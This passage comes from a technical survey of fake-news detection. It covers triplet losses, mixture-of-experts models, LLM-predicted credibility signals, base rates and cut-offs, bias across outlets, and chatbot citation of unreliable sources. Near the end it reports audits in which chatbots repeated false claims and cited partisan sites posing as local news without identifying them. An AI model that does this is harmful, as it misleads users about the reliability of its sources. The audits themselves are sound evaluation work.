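Baly's team also tried a triplet loss, which compares three articles at a time. The anchor a and the positive example p have the same political leaning but come from different outlets. The negative example n comes from the anchor's outlet but has a different leaning. With D as the distance between two articles' lists of numbers, the loss is

max(D(a, p) − D(a, n) + ε, 0)

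If the anchor is 5 units from the positive example and 2 from the negative one, and the margin ε is 1, the loss is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. The loss reaches zero once the negative example is at least 1 unit farther from the anchor than the positive one. Training therefore groups articles by leaning and separates articles that share only an outlet. The team reports sizeable improvements over standard models on new outlets.

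This method can't use projected labels, because it needs differently labelled articles from the same outlet. *POLITICS* (2022), which studies political leaning, avoids this requirement by using triplets of articles. One set of triplets contrasts articles about the same story from outlets with different leanings. Another uses articles about other stories from the anchor's outlet as negative examples, to discourage the model from relying on the outlet's language.

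The same design could work for credibility if reliable and unreliable outlets often cover the same events. Zhou and colleagues found more than 100 articles from over 60 outlets about the US-Canada-Mexico trade agreement in two days of the NELA-GT-2018 dataset.

Zhou's team found that their classifier did better on new outlets that were close to training outlets with the same label, so they built a model that directly optimised the distances between outlets. In preliminary tests, it was not significantly better than the ordinary models. The team takes this as a possible further sign that the models learn the features of particular sites.

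Another explanation is that the classifier's success produced the distances, rather than resulting from them. The experiment could also have missed a small improvement, because accuracy on new outlets varied so much between data splits that the average over five splits has a standard error of about 5 points. The paper gives no figures for the failed method.

### Shared and subject-specific parts

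A classifier can use differences between subject areas instead of suppressing them. Nan's team collected 9,128 Weibo posts in nine areas, with only 236 about science. Training BERT on all nine areas instead of one raised its F1 score on military posts from 0.78 to 0.91 but lowered it on science posts from 0.82 to 0.78.

Their model, MDFEND, contains several "expert" networks. Each expert i converts a post into a list of numbers rᵢ, and a gate decides how much weight aᵢ each one gets:

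v = Σᵢ aᵢ rᵢ, with the weights aᵢ summing to 1

The gate uses the text and its subject-area label, so posts about health and finance can share some experts and differ in others. A final network uses v to classify the post.

MDFEND's overall F1 score was 0.914, compared with 0.880 for a BERT model with frozen weights. Every area appeared in training, so this result shows that MDFEND can combine data from several known areas, but it doesn't show whether MDFEND can handle a new one.

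Zhu's later, harder test used the publication year in place of the subject area. On Weibo posts from 2018, MDFEND's macro-F1 was 0.705, below BERT's 0.760, while on GossipCop MDFEND scored 0.791 and BERT 0.787. The training data contained no posts from 2018, so the gate had learned nothing about that year, which may explain the poor Weibo result.

A gate of this kind also needs an area label for every post. In *FuDFEND*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train a network to estimate how strongly a post belongs to each area, so a story about the cost of a medicine can count as both health and finance. They report better transfer to a dataset without area labels.

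### Style, advertisements and links

Features that depend less on vocabulary may be less tied to one dataset. Hoy and Koulouri (2025), in *An Exploration of Features to Improve the Generalisability of Fake News Detection*, trained classifiers on about 21,000 web pages from NELA's 2020 and 2021 collections, using labels projected from outlet ratings. They then tested the classifiers on pages shared on Facebook that fact-checkers had rated individually. This directly tests whether a classifier can learn to judge articles from ratings of outlets.

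The study compared word-based inputs, five sets of style features and a small language model, LLaMa 3.2 1B, further trained on the NELA pages. It also added four features based on how fake news makes money and spreads: the numbers of advertisements, external links, links to Facebook and links to Twitter.

| Input | Best accuracy on NELA | Best accuracy on fact-checked pages | Average accuracy on fact-checked pages |
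|---|---|---|---|
| Words, including BERT | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| LLaMa 3.2 1B | 1.00 | 0.71 | |
| Style | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Style, advertisements and links | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The last column, calculated from the paper's results, averages the scores across all combinations of features and learning methods. On average, style scores only about one point higher than words. The best scores look more favourable because they were selected from about 30 combinations after the test results were known.

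The style classifiers' errors were more evenly split between fake and true pages than LLaMA's. LLaMA caught 95% of the fake pages but labelled 53% of the true ones fake. One of the two best classifiers using style, advertisements and links caught 77% of the fake pages and labelled 28% of the true ones fake. A different cut-off might have balanced LLaMA's errors too.

The advertisements and links added about two points on average, but they may partly identify the outlet, since a website tends to use the same page layout for all its articles. Hoy and Koulouri do not report removing outlets that appeared in both datasets, so it is unclear how many of the test outlets were new. They also report an accuracy of 0.76 with only 33 features, but they chose these features partly by their importance on the Facebook data, so the result is not a fair test of transfer.

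### Merging many noisy signals

Srba and colleagues argue that detecting credibility signals and then combining them could transfer better than predicting "fake" directly. DCEF uses labelled outlets to learn how to combine its judgements. *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals* (Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2023) uses no labels.

The PASTEL system asks a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to answer 19 questions about each article, such as whether it lacks expert sources, whether its title emphasises something different from the text, and whether it contains insults. The model answers "yes", "no" or "unsure". Every "yes" counts against the article, and "unsure" counts as an abstention.

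A simple majority vote would give good and bad signals equal weight. PASTEL instead estimates the weights from how often the signals agree. Suppose that three signals are right about 90%, 80% and 60% of articles, although nobody knows these figures. If their errors are independent and equally common for true and false articles, signals 1 and 2 will agree on 74% of articles, 1 and 3 on 58%, and 2 and 3 on 56%. Write each agreement rate as c = 2 × agreement − 1, which gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. The accuracy of signal 1 then follows:

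2 × accuracy − 1 = √(0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12) = 0.8, so accuracy = 0.9

The same calculation gives the other two accuracies. The signals' weights, ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. If signal 1 marks an article as false and the other two mark it as true, the weighted sum is 2.20 − 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.40, which corresponds to a 60% probability of misinformation when true and false articles are equally common. A majority vote would have classified the article as true.

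The method gives wrong accuracy estimates if signals tend to make the same errors. If signals 2 and 3 agreed on 65% of articles because both depended on emotional language, the estimated accuracy of signal 1 would fall to 75% and that of signal 2 would rise to 97%. PASTEL uses a fuller model that estimates all the weights together and can account for correlated pairs of signals.

Leite's team tested PASTEL on two collections of political news and two of celebrity news:

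| Method | Macro-F1, same dataset | Macro-F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on labels | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| PASTEL | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| One direct question to the same Llama model | 0.57 | |

PASTEL's scores drop little on other datasets because it learns only the signal weights from its training data. RoBERTa's score of 0.46 is slightly worse than a coin toss, which would score about 0.49 on these datasets. RoBERTa did worst when trained on political news and tested on celebrity news, scoring 0.21 to 0.37. When trained on one celebrity collection and tested on the other, it scored 0.69 and 0.74, close to PASTEL's 0.69 and 0.81.

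No labels from the test datasets influenced PASTEL's weights, which makes this one of the cleaner results. However, RoBERTa is hundreds of times smaller than the Llama model, which may also have been trained on the stories or their fact-checks. One question is whether other reputable outlets failed to report the story, which the model has to answer from memory or guess because its input is only the article. Removing that question hardly changed the score, and no single signal mattered much. The largest average loss was 1.1%, from removing the question about citing documents.

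PASTEL missed 33% of the false articles and wrongly flagged 11% of the true ones. The false articles it caught triggered an average of 7.6 signals, compared with 0.9 for those it missed. A fabricated article that avoids the usual faults of bad journalism is therefore likely to go undetected.

### Adding articles with projected labels

Researchers with a small labelled dataset can also add a large collection such as NELA-GT-2019, but they must decide whether to use its projected labels. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) trained BERT on each of three datasets (FakeNewsNet, ISOT and a collection from Kaggle), alone and with the NELA articles added.

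One version kept NELA's projected labels, while the other ignored them and used virtual adversarial training, a form of semi-supervised learning. This method finds the small change to an article's numerical representation that would most alter the classifier's prediction, then trains the classifier to give the same prediction despite that change. Unlike similarly named adversarial methods, it does not try to hide the outlet.

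| Added to the small dataset | Average macro-F1, same dataset | Average macro-F1, other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| NELA with projected labels | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| NELA without labels | 0.81 | 0.45 |

Semi-supervised learning helped slightly within a dataset but not across datasets. When Kishi and colleagues trained on the Kaggle collection and tested on ISOT, it lowered macro-F1 from 0.82 to 0.62. They suggest that it can reinforce a dataset's biases, because it smooths whatever boundary the classifier has learned from the labelled articles.

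The projected labels raised the score on other datasets by 27 points, but BERT trained on NELA alone averaged 0.74 on the same three test datasets. The small datasets therefore did not improve transfer, and the gain came from replacing a narrow collection with one that covers many publishers. Llama 3.1 averaged 0.71 without additional training.

Kishi and colleagues do not report removing the test datasets' outlets from NELA, so some of the 27 points could come from testing on publishers that were also in the training data. The classifier trained on NELA-GT-2019 scored 0.79 on held-out articles from that collection but 0.61 on NELA-GT-2020, which uses the same labelling rules and has about twice as many outlets. A large collection with projected labels can be a much better starting point than a small dataset and still transfer poorly to the following year's news.

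### Keeping the test setting out of the tuning

Even a strict split can leak information through the validation data. *Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (2026) adds genre, topic and persuasion techniques to a classifier and tests it on new outlets, another political leaning and another credibility level. To test transfer across political leanings, the researchers train on left-leaning mainstream outlets and divide the right-leaning ones between validation and testing. This lets them choose the version that works best on right-leaning outlets, so the test measures how well the method adapts when some labelled examples of the new group are available.

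*Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) uses a stricter design, with two datasets for training and validation and a third only for testing. Its system selects outside evidence that fits the timing of a story. The system did best on two of the three test datasets and slightly worse than a rival system on the other, PolitiFact. Because PolitiFact and GossipCop both come from FakeNewsNet, a classifier tested on one may still benefit from the collection methods the two datasets share.

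## Using the scores: rare falsehoods and unequal errors

An outlet-disjoint test can show how well a classifier handles unfamiliar publishers, but not what share of its warnings will be right on a platform, because that also depends on how common unreliable articles are there. Unreliable articles make up about 40% of misinfo-general, and Zhou and colleagues used an even split of reliable and unreliable articles, but the share on a platform may be far lower.

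### When unreliable articles are rare

Suppose that a platform receives 10,000 articles and that 5% of them (500) are unreliable. Its classifier catches 80% of the unreliable articles and wrongly flags 10% of the reliable ones:

- unreliable articles flagged: 0.80 × 500 = 400
- reliable articles flagged: 0.10 × 9,500 = 950

Only 400 of the 1,350 flags are right, or about 30%. If p is the share of articles that are unreliable, and recall is measured for the unreliable class, then

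share of flags that are right = recall × p / (recall × p + false-alarm rate × (1 − p))

The same classifier gives very different results as p changes:

| Unreliable articles | Flags that are right | MCC |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.70 |
| 40% | 84% | 0.71 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.45 |
| 2% | 14% | 0.31 |

At 5%, the classifier's accuracy is 89.5%, which is worse than the 95% it would get by never flagging anything.

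The true share is hard to establish because it depends on the definition. Across the lists that Bozarth and colleagues compared, the share of news links leading to fake news sites ranged from 2% to 40%. If the classifier had the same error rates at both extremes, 14% of its flags would be right at a 2% share and 84% at a 40% share.

Catching more unreliable articles would barely raise the share of flags that are right. Even if the classifier caught all 500, that share would be only 34%. Reducing false alarms helps much more. With recall still at 80%, half of the flags would be right if the false-alarm rate fell from 10% to 4.2%, and nine in ten if it fell to 0.5%. These calculations assume that the labels are correct. With projected labels, some of the flags counted as right would be on sound articles from unreliable outlets.

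### Choosing a cut-off and an action

A platform can reduce false alarms by raising the cut-off, but it will then miss more unreliable articles. The platform first has to correct the scores for the change in the proportion of unreliable articles. If a classifier was trained on equal numbers of reliable and unreliable articles and only 5% of the articles it now scores are unreliable, an estimated 80% probability that an article is unreliable becomes 17%, and an estimated 95% becomes 50%.

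The best cut-off depends on the harm each kind of error does. Let h be the harm prevented by acting against an unreliable article and d the harm done by acting against a reliable one. Acting is worthwhile if the corrected probability exceeds

d / (d + h)

If wrongly blocking an article does 19 times as much harm as correctly blocking one prevents, the cut-off is 19/20, or 0.95. If a mistaken warning label does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the cut-off is 0.5.

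Blocking needs the highest cut-off because readers cannot notice a mistake in an article they never see. In the example, blocking would remove more than two reliable articles for every unreliable one. Down-ranking, which shows an article to fewer people, does less damage per mistake. A platform can make the reduction proportional to the score, so that articles with nearly the same score are treated nearly the same. But publishers may not know that their articles have been down-ranked, which makes errors hard to contest.

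A label leaves the article in place, and readers can disagree with the label. But if 70% of labels were wrong, readers would have good reason to ignore them. Some might also take the absence of a label as approval, which would make them more likely to believe the 100 unreliable articles that the classifier missed.

A classifier with many false alarms is best used to choose articles for human review. About 30% of flagged articles would be unreliable, compared with 5% of articles chosen at random, so reviewers who read only flagged articles would find about six times as many unreliable ones for the same work. Every review takes time whatever the verdict, so the rule here is different. An article is worth reviewing if its probability of being unreliable, multiplied by h, the value of catching an unreliable article, exceeds the value of the reviewer's time. If catching one is worth the time of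 five reviews, the cut-off is 0.2. The main drawback is delay, since a false story can spread while it waits for review.

Rating outlets instead of articles makes human review much more practical. Misinfo-general has 4.2 million articles from only 488 outlets, few enough for a team of editors to examine each one. But a mistaken outlet rating affects everything the outlet publishes until someone corrects it. *SoK* (Xiao and Mayer, 2023), a review of 248 papers on detecting misinformation, cites research by Asr and colleagues showing that outlet ratings are poor substitutes for article ratings and hide differences in quality between subject areas. An outlet rating is a reasonable basis for deciding where to advertise or which outlets to review first, but removing a particular article calls for evidence about that article.

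Article ratings do not fully avoid collective punishment. A classifier's errors cluster by outlet, so it can flag most of a newspaper's articles even if no one decided to penalise the newspaper.

### Which outlets bear the errors

An average false-alarm rate can hide large differences between groups of outlets. Verhoeven and colleagues used a regression to estimate how an outlet's characteristics affect the share of its articles that DeBERTa labels correctly in misinfo-general. The estimated accuracies were:

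| Type of outlet | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Questionable | 46% | 46% | 31% |
| Conspiracy or pseudoscience | 32% | 79% | 31% |
| Satire | 7% | – | 14% |

DeBERTa wrongly flags about 21% of articles from reliable right-leaning outlets as questionable, compared with 7% for reliable centrist ones. It also misses a larger share of articles from questionable outlets on the right than on the left or in the centre. It therefore separates reliable from questionable outlets less well on the right, even though most of the unreliable outlets in its training data lean that way. A different cut-off for right-leaning outlets could reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other.

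Suppose that 5% of the articles in each political group came from questionable outlets. About 26% of the flags on centrist articles would be correct, compared with 15% on left-leaning articles and 7% on right-leaning ones. For right-leaning articles, flagging would be little better than picking at random. If questionable outlets published a larger share of these articles, more of the flags would be correct, but DeBERTa would still wrongly flag a fifth of the articles from reliable right-leaning outlets. This problem is separate from the dispute over whether human ratings are biased, because the comparison treats MBFC's ratings as correct.

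DeBERTa is least accurate on satire because it usually labels satire reliable, while misinfo-general counts it as unreliable. This error matters for a search engine that answers factual questions, which should leave satire out, but not for a social network, which has no reason to suppress it.

DeBERTa also labels articles from small outlets less accurately. Each tenfold increase in the number of an outlet's training articles multiplied the odds of a correct label by 1.91. A hundredfold increase therefore multiplies them by 1.91², or about 3.65. The paper gives 3.82, which is 1.91 doubled rather than squared. If DeBERTa correctly labelled 70% of the articles from an outlet with 10 training articles, it would correctly label 89% of those from a similar outlet with 1,000.

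Another experiment suggests that well-known reliable outlets benefit from being in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues trained the model 15 times on articles from 2021, leaving each outlet out of five runs. This made little difference for most outlets. Those it did affect were mostly large and reliable, including the BBC and CBS News. The model was less confident of their correct label when it had not trained on them. An equally reliable outlet that is too new or too small to be in the collection would not have this advantage.

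DeBERTa most easily identified the unreliable outlets with the most extreme conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. It classified reliable outlets less accurately when their factual records were weaker. It is therefore least dependable in the middle of the scale, where a platform would most need help.

### Research tasks and what platforms need

Speed is a main argument for automatic detection, but researchers seldom test whether their systems work on breaking news. Xiao and Mayer found that fewer than 10% of the methods in their review had been tried on current data and fewer than 5% in real time. The few studies that ran real-time tests reported steep drops in performance.

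One of these studies, by Hounsel and colleagues, examined website registration and hosting. Only 34% of the disinformation sites in its training data were still active, compared with all of the real news sites, so a classifier could have learned to recognise dead websites. In real use, the classifier was also applied to a different mix of sites, since most websites carry no news.

Xiao and Mayer also tested a neural network that Nasir and colleagues had published in 2021. It reached 99.5% accuracy on ISOT. Xiao and Mayer then collected 100 recent articles from Reuters and 100 from The New York Times, and made half of each set false by changing names, negating verbs and altering statistics, while keeping the house style the same. Accuracy was 51% on the Reuters set and 49% on the New York Times set, no better than guessing. A platform has to expect such changes, because people who spread false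 stories can adapt their stories to get past a classifier. Only one of the article-level studies in the review included a test against deliberate evasion, in which accuracy fell from over 80% to about 50%.

Platforms rely heavily on reports from users and decisions by human moderators. Software extends those decisions, for example by finding posts similar to ones that people have already flagged. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its third-party fact-checking programme with notes written by users. Xiao and Mayer recommend more research on combining human judgement with software, including how to show reviewers urgent cases first. They also advise researchers to consider from the start what harm each kind of error would do.

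Their criticism applies best to classifiers trained on older article collections. They mostly don't discuss language models, and newer ones can search for evidence about a story on the day it appears. That removes one obstacle to real-time use, but these models still need to be tested for false alarms in settings where unreliable articles are rare.

### Ratings inside chatbots

Chatbots have created a new use for outlet ratings, because they choose which websites to cite and often combine several into one answer. On May 12, 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would show its scores beside the sources cited in ChatGPT and Gemini. If ChatGPT cites the Russian state news agency TASS, for example, the user sees a score of 15 out of 100 and advice to "proceed with maximum caution". The ratings are not built into the chatbots, so users need the extension, which costs $4.95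 a month. It covers more than 13,000 sites, but a recently founded site may have no score.

According to the announcement, leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time when asked about controversial news topics, a rate NewsGuard called alarming. A test that NewsGuard ran with the US broadcaster NPR in July 2026 gave a similar figure. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that six chatbots correctly debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three-quarters of the time. They failed less often than ordinary search engines, which counted as failing if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either. Sources also seemed to matter, since Claude cited state-aligned websites more often in answers that failed to debunk a story than in those that succeeded.

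In September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in Politico of how seven chatbots used partisan websites that look like local newspapers. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers about elections cited at least one such site, and that only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. The citation rate ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. Each chatbot gave only about 24 answers, so smaller differences between them mean little. The prompts concerned 12 partisan sites chosen in advance, so the audit does not show how often chatbots cite such sites when answering ordinary election questions.

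NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it reported, so it has an interest in making chatbots look unreliable. But anyone can repeat such a test, and NPR found a similar pattern in October. Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported that ChatGPT used a network of these websites, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of those tested. One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same candidate.

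Credibility scores may be a weak defence against such websites, which can mislead readers about their purpose without publishing anything false. Under NewsGuard's weights, a site that hides its owners, does not reveal who is in charge and mixes news with opinion loses 25 points. If it passes every other criterion, it scores 75 and is rated "generally credible". Readers would learn more from a notice that a political group runs the site than from the score.

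NewsGuard also uses its ratings to choose which outlets its own chatbot can draw on. The chatbot answers only from the roughly 12,000 sites that NewsGuard considers generally reliable, out of more than 36,000 it has rated. This excludes new hoax sites before anyone detects them, but it also excludes honest outlets that NewsGuard hasn't rated yet. Those outlets can lose money as well as readers. *NewsGuard brings fact-checking chatbot to five European countries* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that participating publishers receive a share of the revenue when the chatbot cites their work.
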